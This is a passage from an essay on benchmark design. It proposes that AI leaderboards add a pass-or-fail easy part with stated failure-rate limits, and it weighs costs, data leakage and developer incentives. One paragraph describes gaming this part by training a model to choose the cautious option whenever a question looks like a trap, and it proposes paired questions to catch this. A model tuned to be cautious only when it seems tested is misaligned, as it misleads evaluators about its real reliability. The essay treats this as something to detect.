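| Purpose | Rank models | Check that the failure rate is below a stated limit |
| Items | Questions that current models get right about half the time | Ordinary requests from a stated target distribution, plus questions retired from the hard part |
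| Size | A few hundred, chosen adaptively | At least 299 different items for a limit of 1%, or 2,995 for 0.1% |
| Result | Estimated ability | Pass or fail, with the estimated failure rate and its upper limit |
| When models do well | Add harder questions | Keep the questions and lower the limit |

The leaderboard would rank only models that pass the easy part, so a high score on hard questions could not make up for failing it. This resembles how Anthropic privately arranges its capability and regression tests, except that buyers would see both results. Evaluators would also rerun a sample of the easy items eight times each and report pass^8.

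Under a pass mark, developers far from the mark gain little by improving, which is the incentive problem seen in Chicago's schools. Publishing the failure rate alongside the pass-or-fail result would reduce this problem, as would lowering the failure rate allowed for a pass over time.

### Objections to the easy part

One objection is that agent tasks, unlike short questions, are expensive to run. In 2024, one attempt at a τ-bench retail task cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer, so 3,000 attempts would have cost about $1,800. Writing enough tasks would probably cost far more, since the retail set has only 115. A limit of 1% is more realistic for agents.

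Easy questions can also leak into training data. Generating versions of a question from a template makes the answers harder to memorize, but developers can still train on the template. Users benefit if this training fixes a real weakness, though the measured failure rate no longer represents other kinds of requests. Evaluators would need to keep some templates private and write new ones for each round.

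These benchmarks also attract little publicity, because "all leading models passed" is not newsworthy. Licensing examinations have the same drawback, but employers and regulators require a pass. AI leaderboards lack that backing unless buyers ask for the result. Reporting failure rates instead of accuracy might attract more attention, since "fails twice as often" is easier to grasp than 99.94% against 99.97%.

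Developers could also game the easy part. They might submit a model at an effort setting that few customers pay for, or train it to choose the cautious option whenever a question looks like a trap. Evaluators can test the model at its default setting and include paired questions like those in CORE-100, where caution is right in one version and wrong in the other. They cannot prevent a developer from working only on the tested categories, but sampling new requests from the target distribution would make that less rewarding.

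### Whether developers would respond

No known study shows that any of these designs has changed what AI developers work on. The nearest evidence is research such as *CAST* (2026), which presents a method for training reliable tool-using agents and evaluates them with pass^k on τ-bench. This suggests that some researchers are working to improve pass^k, but it is weak evidence of priorities at large companies.

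Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency improved much less than accuracy in the models they tested, most of which came out after Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k. This is only weak evidence that developers ignore measures like pass^k, because benchmarks that include it often feature single-attempt success more prominently.

A leaderboard could test the effect by adding an easy part with a pass mark in randomly chosen subjects and leaving the others unchanged. If the pass mark influenced developers, errors on new easy questions should fall faster in the chosen subjects over the next few generations of models. Developers could try methods such as ReMind's regular review of mastered problems. General improvements would reduce errors in both groups of subjects, so the comparison could underestimate the effect.
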